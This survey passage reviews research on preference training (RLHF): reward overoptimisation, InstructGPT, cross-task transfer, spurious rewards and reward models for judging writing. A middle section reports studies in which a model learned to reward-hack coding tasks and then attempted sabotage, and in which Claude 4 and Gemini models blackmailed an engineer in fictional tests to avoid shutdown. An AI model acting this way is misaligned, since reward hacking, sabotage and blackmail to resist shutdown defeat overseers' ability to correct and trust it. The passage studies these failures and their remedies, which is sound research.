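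The same project produced an early measurement of overoptimisation in a language model. The team trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties, so each moved further from the supervised model to increase its reward, and asked labellers to judge the summaries. At first, people liked the summaries more as the predicted reward rose. The summaries they liked most had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of human-written summaries. Beyond that point, quality fell while the predicted reward kept rising, and eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

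In one post, a 28-year-old asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. A summary typical of the supervised model repeats the question. A heavily optimised policy wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by invented reasons for the delay, a string of question marks and a plea to "change this" in coarse language. The reward model was trained on comparisons of fairly normal summaries, so it had no sound basis for scoring anything so strange.

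### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to whatever customers had typed into OpenAI's experimental web interface. Labellers classed about 57% of the prompts as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% as classification or question answering. The researchers started with GPT-3, a family of models with up to 175 billion parameters.

A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. They also ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The test prompts came from customers whose requests were not in the training data.

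Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because InstructGPT had also learned from demonstrations. The team therefore measured several models against the same baseline, the largest SFT model. Plain GPT-3 did worst. Giving it a prompt that two of the researchers had each spent an hour trying to perfect improved it considerably. SFT did better still, and preference training did best.

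At the largest size, labellers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points) and to GPT-3 with the special prompt 71% of the time (±4). Its win rate against the SFT baseline was 73.4% (±2). This last figure best measures what preference training added to demonstrations, although, as with Tülu 3, no baseline was trained on more demonstrations instead.

As another control, the team fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. These collections lean towards tasks that an automatic metric can grade. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN and T0 models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively, and both models also did worse than the SFT model, which was trained on far fewer examples. Training on many easily graded tasks evidently did not prepare a model well for what customers wanted.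 The public collections also lacked the variety of real requests, and the team thinks both the kind of task and the lack of variety contributed.

Preference training initially made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at some easily graded tasks, including reading comprehension and translating French into English. Mixing some of the pretraining text into reinforcement learning reversed much of this decline without making labellers like the outputs less. Raising the KL penalty worked less well, because it reduced the reward substantially and never fully restored reading comprehension.

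### Whose preferences did the model learn?

If InstructGPT had merely learned the quirks of the labellers who supplied its training data, other people should have liked it less. The team hired a second group from the same agencies, without giving them the screening test the original labellers had passed. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers did. Members of the second group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original labellers.

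The researchers ran a similar check on the reward model. They divided the training labellers into five groups, trained the model on the choices of four and tested whether it could predict the choices of the fifth. Its accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data. Two labellers agree about 73% of the time, so the model predicted the choices of a labeller it had not been trained on almost as well as another labeller would have.

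Both checks involved a narrow set of people. The training labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. Most comparisons were labelled by only one person to limit costs, so the team could not tell which prompts were contested. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) acknowledges that the results don't establish how the models perform with broader groups of users, or on prompts where people disagree about the right behaviour.

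InstructGPT also improved on some measures other than general preference. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only what is in the source, labellers found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's. When a prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. This advantage disappeared without that request, and InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for it. InstructGPT showed no improvement on two tests of social bias. These results are consistent with InstructGPT having become better at doing what a prompt asks, including when it asks for toxic text.

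### Examples from other languages and code

More than 96% of the training data was in English, and very little involved code. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could still follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about programs. They called this promising evidence that the model had learned a general notion of following instructions.

The researchers illustrate this with examples but did not measure it. One French prompt asks for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responds with more story prompts, while InstructGPT writes the story. Another prompt asks what a list does in a short program. InstructGPT gives a sensible explanation that is not quite correct, and GPT-3 offers a set of multiple-choice options. The researchers chose prompts that would show the behaviour but did not select among the outputs. They also note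 that InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language, and that GPT-3 answered the programming question about half the time.

The examples compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 and leave out the SFT model. A model trained only on the English demonstrations might have written the French story just as well, so that ability may not have come from the comparisons. Much of it must have come from pretraining, since GPT-3 could already perform these tasks with more careful prompting. OpenAI suggests that the whole procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and cites as evidence that the later training used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. The model is therefore unlikely to have learned French or programming in the later stages, but this doesn't show whether demonstrations or comparisons taught it to use them on request.

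Unwanted habits may have spread in the same way. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that the result depended on too many factors to predict accurately. The researchers suspect that their instructions to reward humility led labellers to favour answers that hedge, and that the reward model learned this preference. This too is an illustration, and they did not test the explanation.

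### New prompts, new tasks and work that is hard to judge

Preference training improved on supervised training alone when models were tested on new prompts. Stiennon's team found this with new posts, and Ouyang's team found it with requests from new customers, using judges who had supplied no training data. The robot and Atari experiments add evidence that a learned reward can extend well beyond the behaviour people have judged. Leike and colleagues estimated that people needed to review only about 0.1% of what the agent did in those experiments.

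The evidence for generalisation to new tasks is much weaker. Christiano and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game and each robot, so nothing carried over from one to another. Gandhi and colleagues reused a network trained to judge backflips and found that it helped a robot learn to hop. The robot earned a reward of 767, against 433 with a network trained from scratch. But the reused network had learned from similarity ratings, and it needed 55 new ones for hopping. The news articles were a new kind of text, but the task was the same. The InstructGPT test prompts covered many tasks, but the training prompts covered the same broad range. A proper test would leave a whole kind of task out of the comparisons and then measure performance on it, as later controlled studies did.

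None of the three projects tested tasks that are too hard for people to judge. A labeller can read a Reddit post in a minute, and the InstructGPT labellers were generally told to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. In its account of the summarisation project, OpenAI left for future work questions that would take a person a lot of research to check.

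## Does the training carry over to tasks nobody compared?

None of the projects from 2017 to 2022 tested a model on a kind of task left entirely out of its training. Yin, Fu and colleagues came closer in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). They trained copies of one base model on mathematics, general questions or conversation, and tested every copy on mathematics, programming and conversation. Training on conversation improved mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics also improved conversation, but far less than training on conversation did.

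### Separating the prompts from the reward

Developers usually apply a reward model to chat prompts and a verifier to maths prompts. If the two resulting models differ, either the prompts or the reward could be the cause, so Yin and colleagues varied them separately. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Each run went through 5,000 prompts 15 times, with the same PPO settings and no KL penalty.

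The maths prompts were competition problems, and the web prompts were questions from several fields, mostly science and engineering. Both sets had known answers. The chat prompts were open requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. A verifier compared the model's final answer with the known one. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, scored the whole response without being given the known answer.

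| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

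MATH500 measures the percentage of competition math problems the model solved, and HumanEval the percentage of short programming tasks. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use open-ended requests, and their scores reflect how often another language model prefers the model's response to one from a version of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for response length.

The evidence that training transfers to new tasks is that the chat run improved at mathematics and programming, and the maths runs improved at conversation. All five runs ended within about two points of each other on MATH500, but their AlpacaEval scores ranged from 29.9 to 61.2. The 61.2 is not evidence of transfer, because AlpacaEval consists of open requests much like the chat prompts.

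### Why did chat training improve mathematics?

People's comparisons of conversations may teach a reward model something general about good answers, which then helps with mathematics. The experiment can't establish this, because it varied the prompts on which the policy practised and not the comparisons behind the reward model. That reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, learned from a large general collection of comparisons, which may well have included mathematics and code. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may encode some aspects of correctness. They got similar results in mathematics with two smaller reward models, but all three had learned from the same comparisons. Testing the idea properly would require removing every comparison about mathematics and code, fitting a new reward model and repeating the chat run.

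About 4.4% of the chat prompts (about 220) concerned mathematics or statistics, and 24% concerned technology and computing. Roughly a third of the chat prompts came from FLAN, the collection of mostly gradable language tasks that Ouyang and colleagues had used as a control for InstructGPT.

The model probably didn't learn much new mathematics from so few problems. In a smaller run with about 1,000 chat prompts, its MATH500 score rose from 71.6 to 76.4. A run that went through the 5,000 prompts only once reached 77.2, which is most of the improvement from the full 15 passes. Programming improved by 24 points in the maths run with a verifier, although its prompts contained almost no programming. These results suggest that training made the model better at using abilities it already had.

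The results on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, show the same pattern. The team drew 32 answers to each of 90 problems. A single answer from the base model was correct 7.7% of the time, but at least one of the 32 was correct for 33.3% of the problems. After chat training, the figures were 11.7% and 36.7%. The model was now about 50% more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but the share of problems it could solve within 32 attempts had hardly changed.

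Part of the improvement may be better presentation. Yin and colleagues tested this by classifying the MATH500 errors. Only 1.8% of the base model's responses had correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% after chat training. But they also counted responses that degenerated into repetition or merely restated the problem as reasoning errors, so some of the fall could come from the model learning to finish its answers.

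Base models often fail in such ways. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base wrote line breaks in its programs as literal characters so often that the team had to repair 239 of its answers on MBPP, another programming test. The repairs raised its score from 9.8 to 43.1. When a score depends that much on formatting, almost any training that makes the formatting more consistent will look like an improvement in programming.

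### Gains from rewards with no information

Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the reward did not depend on whether an answer was right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards for correct answers. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), the Qwen models also improved when the reward depended only on the format of an answer, or even favoured incorrect answers.

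Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues argue that when the reward is random, clipping (the rule in PPO-style algorithms that limits each update) amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in a style that resembles computer code, which works well on these problems.

Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test. When shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that training on uninformative rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

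The remaining explanation is that strong models in general improve when trained with random rewards. Its supporters calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to matter, and they report gains in models outside the Qwen family. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), for example, a version of OLMo 2 rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after training on strings of random tokens instead of problems, with rewards decided by coin tosses. The gains depended on leaving an instruction to solve a maths problem in the prompt. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), a study of clipping and random rewards, notes that the starting scores of Qwen's maths models depend heavily on prompt format, so studies with different prompts can give different estimates of how much there was to gain.

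This matters for the chat result because the policy was again a Qwen model and MATH500 was again the main test. Yin and colleagues used the newer Qwen3 and didn't include a run with random rewards, so nobody knows how much of the 7.6-point gain such a run would have reproduced. Memorised answers can't fully explain the improvement, since single-attempt results also improved on AIME 2026, which took place after Qwen3 came out. But a good explanation is still that the training made the model's output steadier in general, which could happen even if the comparisons contained nothing about mathematics.

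The best check in the study is a repeat with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Chat training raised that model's MATH500 score from 43.6 to 47.2, which is 18 more problems out of 500. On HumanEval, it solved three more tasks out of 164. Training on mathematics with a verifier gave almost the same results, so the finding that chat prompts work about as well as maths prompts holds for Llama too. But the improvement in mathematics is small, and the improvement in programming is close to nothing. The team used a Llama model that had already been through instruction training, because they found that the base version did not follow instructions reliably, and that earlier training may already have produced the easy gains.

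### Does the improvement in conversation hold up?

The open-ended results have a different weakness. A language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, chose the winners, and no person judged the answers. If this model and the reward model both favour a certain kind of answer, training against the reward model will raise the score whether or not people would like the result.

Yin and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judge three of the runs again. Gemini gave the chat run 21.9 on AlpacaEval and the maths run with a verifier 8.9. The order is unchanged, but the gap falls from 31 points to 13. Both judges therefore favour chat training, but the size of its advantage depends a great deal on the judge. The two language models may also share preferences that people lack.

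Length is also a concern here, as it was for the Reddit summaries, because the chat run's typical AlpacaEval response was 729 tokens long and the maths run's was about 440. Correcting the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting lowered the chat run's from 79.4 to 77.0 and the maths run's from 64.2 to 62.8, so the advantage of chat training hardly changed. Using the smaller reward models cut the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to about 54, still far above any run with a verifier. Chat training also did better in Llama, where it raised the AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 35.1, while the verifier runs reached only about 23.

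Much of the 57-point rise over the Qwen base model has nothing to do with preferences, however. Training on maths with a verifier used no information about what people like, yet it raised the score from 4.3 to 29.9, which is 45% of the rise that chat training produced. The base model was a very weak starting point for this test. On Arena-Hard, a quarter of its responses hit the length limit, compared with about 3% after maths training and 1.4% after chat training. A model that has only learned to answer the question and stop will win many more comparisons. The difference between 29.9 and 61.2 is a better measure of the combined effect of the reward model and chat prompts.

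The maths run with a reward model is the closest test of whether preference training on one kind of task improves another. This model trained only on competition problems, but its reward came from comparisons. On AlpacaEval, it scored 4.4 points higher than the model trained with a verifier on the same problems. The same change of reward added 12.7 points when the training prompts were web questions. Yin and colleagues infer that the reward model helps more when responses to a prompt can differ in more than the final answer. Two correct solutions to a competition problem give it little to compare, whereas two explanations of an economics question may differ in clarity, detail and tone. How much the training carries over also depends on the starting model. In Llama, replacing the verifier with the reward model on maths prompts added 6.6 points, about half the gain from replacing both the prompts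 and the reward.

Later training can also undo part of the improvement. After the chat run, maths training with a verifier reduced the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2. Training on web questions with a verifier instead reduced it only to 60.4.

As a control, the team trained the model to imitate 5,000 example conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, instead of using reinforcement learning. Both scores fell, to 2.6 on AlpacaEval and 46.2 on MATH500, which shows that training on more chat-style text is not enough to raise them. The result doesn't show that comparisons beat good demonstrations, because the team tried only one chat dataset and the reinforcement learning runs used about 61,000 responses generated by the model itself.

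### Earlier evidence on unfamiliar prompts

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic comparison of preference training and training on demonstrations on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news articles, as Stiennon and colleagues had done. They also tested models trained to follow instructions on two unfamiliar sets of prompts, AlpacaEval and a set of instructions with several steps that built on each other. GPT-4 judged the outputs.

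RLHF scored higher than supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. This doesn't by itself show that RLHF generalises better, because a model that starts ahead can lose as much as the other and still finish ahead. Kirk and colleagues therefore also measured how far each model's score dropped. On news articles and AlpacaEval, the drops were about the same for both methods. On the multi-step instructions, the hardest test, the RLHF model's score dropped much less. When the two models were compared directly, RLHF's advantage was slightly larger on AlpacaEval than on familiar prompts, by about 3.5 percentage points. The results support the view that RLHF generalises better when prompts change a lot, but only one test involved such a change.

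The summarisation experiment also helps show which model is responsible when performance drops. The reward model predicted people's choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit summaries and 71.6% on news summaries, but people also agreed less about the news summaries, which may explain the whole difference. Best-of-16 sampling, in which the reward model picks from the SFT model's summaries, got worse on news by as much as the SFT model alone did. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the loss came from the model that wrote the summaries rather than the reward model.

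The improvement came with a loss of variety. When the team drew 16 summaries of the same post from each model, the RLHF model's summaries shared more wording and were closer in meaning than the SFT model's. The models did not differ on a third measure, based on whether the summaries contradicted one another. The RLHF model's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, which the team took as evidence that RLHF pulls a model towards one style whatever the input.

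Kirk and colleagues found that raising the KL penalty, which should have preserved more of the starting model's variety, reduced both variety and performance. They measured these effects only for summaries. Their measures were poorly suited to the longer outputs of the instruction-following models, so the differences there were not meaningful. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect different kinds of variety, so the loss does not come from preference training alone.

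A narrower range of outputs may be harmless for summaries, but it matters more for stories, because a model can write better stories on average and still write nearly the same one each time.

### When good conduct in chat does not extend to agents

The studies so far measured how good the model's answers were. Developers also use preference training to shape conduct, such as refusing to help with a crime, but the evidence that this carries over is much weaker. The clearest failures involve agents, which are models that use tools and take a series of actions instead of only replying.

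In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks that Anthropic uses in training. The model then misbehaved in other ways, sometimes attempting sabotage. The team tried to correct this with RLHF on ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in tests that resembled chat but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Using more varied prompts in RLHF was one of the remedies that worked.

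That model had learned its bad behaviour in a deliberate experiment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in a released product. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the data meant to make these models helpful, honest and harmless was chat-based RLHF data without tool use. The team concluded that the main cause was this gap in the safety training, rather than some part of the training accidentally rewarding such behaviour. Where the safety training had not reached, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. Consistent with this, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

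Blackmail by a chat model is not in itself evidence that RLHF failed to generalise, because it can have other causes. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced blackmail by a version of Google's Gemini largely to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate the responses of another model, its teacher. Having a different teacher answer a small set of the training prompts removed the behaviour, but deleting those prompts did not.

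Most of the remedies in *Teaching Claude Why* use supervised fine-tuning instead of comparisons, because it was quicker to test. The team first wrote scenarios that tempted an AI to misbehave, much like those in the test, and trained the model to imitate about 10,000 responses in which the AI resisted. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included reasoning about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such responses brought it to about 1%.

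A less similar kind of example, in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well. Three million tokens of this advice had the same effect as 85 million tokens of scenarios in which the model itself was tempted. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

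The team also tried a method closer to pretraining, in which they trained models on documents about those principles and on stories of AIs behaving admirably. A large, carefully made set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic summarises a related project, *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), in similar terms, saying that a model generalises better from alignment training if it first learns what its principles say.

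One experiment changed the reinforcement learning itself, so it bears more directly on preference training. The original prompts were harmful requests in plain chats. The researchers kept these requests but added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions. The tools didn't help with the task, and every conversation had a human user. Varying the setting in this way still made misbehaviour in the agentic tests fall faster during training, and the benefit was small but statistically significant.

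Lindsey (2026), also writing from Anthropic, is less encouraging overall. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He is describing Anthropic's alignment training as a whole, of which comparisons are one part, and his source is a statement of research plans, not a controlled experiment.

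Some training fixes carry over to new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the failure on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and in larger models. The methods were not limited to training on comparisons, however. Each one targeted a single known failure and was tested on that failure, so the results do not show whether the training carries over to other kinds of conduct.

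### Why some effects spread and others do not

The broad and narrow results are compatible if training changes general habits, such as finishing an answer and keeping to the question, more easily than it extends a rule of conduct to a new setting. These habits help with almost any prompt, but a base model follows them unreliably, so many kinds of training can strengthen them and raise scores in several areas at once. This would explain why maths scores improved by about the same amount whether the training prompts were chats or maths problems, and why they improved less in a Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions.

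Rules of conduct are harder to extend because the training data may not show how widely they apply. Suppose the reward favours refusing harmful requests, and every training prompt is a plain chat. "Refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in plain chats" then earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning does not favour the wider rule. What the model does as an agent depends on how similarly it represents chats and agentic tasks, and on what it learned in pretraining. If some of the prompts mention tools, the narrow rule no longer earns the full reward. That is a plausible reason why adding unused tools improved conduct in agentic tests, though Kutasov and colleagues did not examine what the model had learned internally.

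Theory gives limited support to this account. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove that the generalisation error of an RLHF policy shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training examples. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features. More chats would not provide that coverage if none contained the features that matter when a model acts as an agent.

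The reward model must also score answers well on the new tasks. Yin and colleagues used one that apparently scored maths answers accurately, so its scores were useful even when the policy was trained on maths prompts. Anthropic's reward model was less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. When Kutasov and colleagues used it to select examples of good conduct in the tempting scenarios, the resulting model did worse than one trained on examples chosen by a language model with written instructions. They believe the reward model was poorly calibrated on appropriate behaviour in those scenarios. More training against such a reward model could not have closed the gap, however well the policy generalised.

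Some of the contrast comes from what the tests measure. AlpacaEval averages over 805 ordinary requests, so a model can score well even if it behaves terribly in a few rare situations. The blackmail tests put the model in such situations and count every failure. A model could improve on both kinds of prompt and look broadly better on AlpacaEval, but still look unsafe on the blackmail tests.

Yin and colleagues tested only single replies without tools, and their models had no safety training. An experiment combining the two lines of research would train policies on the same requests, with and without tools in the prompt, and score both the quality of their answers and their conduct as agents. It would also need a reward model trained on known comparisons, and a run with random rewards to show how much the policies improve without those comparisons.

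## Can a reward model judge work that has no right answer?

In many comparisons, one answer gets a fact wrong or ignores the request. A reward model that detects such errors will usually match people's choices on these pairs, even if it has learned nothing about taste. To measure how well reward models predict choices between two sound pieces of work, researchers first have to remove the pairs where an error decides the choice.

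### Writing with the errors removed

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench for this purpose. Two creative writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, from poems and fantasy stories to marketing emails, and a language model expanded the outlines into full prompts. Twenty language models then wrote five responses to each prompt. An automated filter discarded about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt.

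Eleven trained annotators helped score the remaining responses from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The team kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts did not differ too much in length. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

The team tested two kinds of reward model. A scalar reward model, the standard kind in RLHF, gives each text a number. A generative reward model reads both texts in a comparison and writes a verdict, and in this study it wrote out some reasoning first.

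| Reward model | Kind | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |

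The scalar models averaged 52.7% over both languages, little better than guessing. The three generative models averaged about 65%, and one of them did barely better than the scalar models. Ying and colleagues contrast the scalar average with 81.8% for generative models, which is one model's score in one language.

The scalar average includes AceMath-7B, a reward model for mathematics, which makes it a questionable summary of how scalar models judge writing. AceMath-7B's English scores also match those of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% on 1,200 pairs, far above the range that guessing would produce, so it did learn something relevant.

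Fourteen general-purpose language models averaged 53.9% when simply asked to choose the better text. Newer models have not done much better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used 526 of the pairs and found accuracies of 53% to 57% for GPT-5.2, depending on the instructions, and 61% to 64% for Qwen3-32B.

Accuracy also varies widely between genres. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80% of English poems and 35% of English scripts. AceMath-7B scored 18% on Chinese poems and 62% on Chinese role-play. Ying and colleagues conclude that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb for each genre.

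Some of these genres have too few pairs to show that. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poems are multiples of one eleventh, and those for Chinese role-play are multiples of one thirteenth, so AceMath's swing is probably the difference between 2 out of 11 and 8 out of 13. The English scripts are better evidence, even though there seem to be only 23 pairs, because 13 of the 14 general-purpose models scored below 50% on them and several scored around 20%. So many models would be very unlikely to score below 50% if each were guessing independently, so they probably share a preference that the annotators did not have.

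### Stories that Reddit readers voted for

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) inferred people's preferences from votes on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, where users write stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. The team paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with more votes as the winner.

Votes depend on more than the story, so the team filtered the pairs. They kept only stories with at least ten votes and dropped pairs with similar vote totals. They also required the winner to be the newer story, so that it could not have won by being visible for longer. The winner was still the longer story in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the team removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This left 43,827 pairs from before 2023 for training and 2,480 later pairs for testing.

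Scalar and generative reward models trained on these pairs both picked the story with more votes 78% of the time. The best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73%, and two small open models scored just under 60%. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later reached 80.7% in *UniCreative* with an 8-billion-parameter generative model, trained on the same data, that first writes criteria suited to the prompt.

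The filtering mattered more than the number of pairs. When Fein and colleagues trained a small reward model on far larger sets without the timing rule, its accuracy levelled off at 65%. Without the length balancing, it levelled off at 70%, and the model was strongly biased towards the longer story.

The team then tested whether the trained reward model could judge new stories. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Between 10 and 13 online workers compared each pair. The workers preferred the best-rated story 57% of the time and the worst-rated one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

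This is a weak result, because each pair consisted of the stories the reward model scored highest and lowest out of 64, which should have been easy to tell apart. Fein and colleagues see the result as confirmation that training on Reddit votes generalises to new writing, but also as a sign that reward models could improve a lot.

### Why do the two benchmarks disagree?

The most obvious difference is that the LitBench reward models were trained on the task, using tens of thousands of stories from the same forum, while the models in WritingPreferenceBench were trained on other kinds of comparison.

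Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) also found in *StoryAlign* that specialised training helps. In their test, a model picks the best of four stories, so guessing would score 25%. Four of the eight existing scalar reward models did worse than that, and the best general-purpose model, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories scored 75.0%. But language models ranked most of the test stories, with people checking the rankings. For many of the training pairs, the researchers also assumed that a human story was better than an AI's rewriting of it.

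Training cannot explain the whole gap, because models with no special training for either benchmark also did much better on LitBench. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% on LitBench and 49% on the English half of WritingPreferenceBench, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70% and 57%. The instructions may account for some of the gap, since Fein and colleagues tried several versions and kept the best. But most of it must come from the texts or the labels.

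Length does not explain it either. LitBench removed length as a clue, which makes its pairs harder. In WritingPreferenceBench, the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at about 960 and 790. A model that favours long texts would therefore have had some advantage there, which may account for part of the 81.8%.

Who wrote the texts may be a better explanation. The Reddit stories came from thousands of amateurs, whose skill and ideas vary widely. Language models wrote all the texts in WritingPreferenceBench, and a filter removed the worst of them. When the LitBench team switched from Reddit stories to stories by two language models, their own reward model fell from 78% to 57% and Claude fell to chance, close to the results on WritingPreferenceBench. Neither team varied only the authorship, so this remains a guess.

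The labels also measure different things. A vote total combines the reactions of many readers, so one person's odd taste has little effect on it. But it also depends on what is popular on the forum. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs, they noticed that winners often had a twist or a surprising joke. A model can learn to look for those features without being able to judge other kinds of writing. Annotators working from a rubric consider each text more carefully, but there are only three of them, so one person can decide which text wins.

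### Does it help to reason before judging?

Written reasoning doesn't consistently make reward models better at judging subjective quality. Ying and colleagues suggest it is necessary, because their most accurate reward model reasons before it answers. But their two weaker generative models reason too, and general-purpose models with reasoning did no better than those without. On the writing tasks in another benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), a scalar reward model scored 67.7% and a generative one 62.4%. In LitBench, adding written reasoning to the generative reward model reduced its accuracy from 78% to 72%.

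How a reward model learns to reason may matter more than whether it reasons. The LitBench model learned by imitating explanations written by GPT-4.1. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared several ways of training a 4-billion-parameter model to judge Reddit stories, using a larger model's verdicts as the labels. The model's accuracy was 60.0% before training, 64.7% after imitating another model's reasoning, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for reaching the right verdict. At every size, models trained with this kind of reinforcement learning were more accurate than models that answered immediately, but training a writing model against the more accurate judge often gave worse results.

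Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that a model comparing two texts can pick the right one for bad reasons, because there are only two possible answers. The reward then reinforces those reasons. In mathematics, by contrast, a model is unlikely to reach the right answer by accident.

### Learning which research ideas succeed

Citations serve as a kind of vote total for scientists. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained language models to predict which of two papers other researchers would cite more. They used 720,341 pairs of papers from the preprint server arXiv, matched by subfield and date, in which one paper had clearly more citations. Each model received only the titles, abstracts and dates, wrote out its reasoning, and received a reward if it picked the more cited paper.

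The team showed each test pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right paper both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always picked the first paper would score 0%. This is why the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, started at about 5% on the main test, and much of its large improvement came from learning to pick the same paper in both orders. The results for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which started much higher, are more informative.

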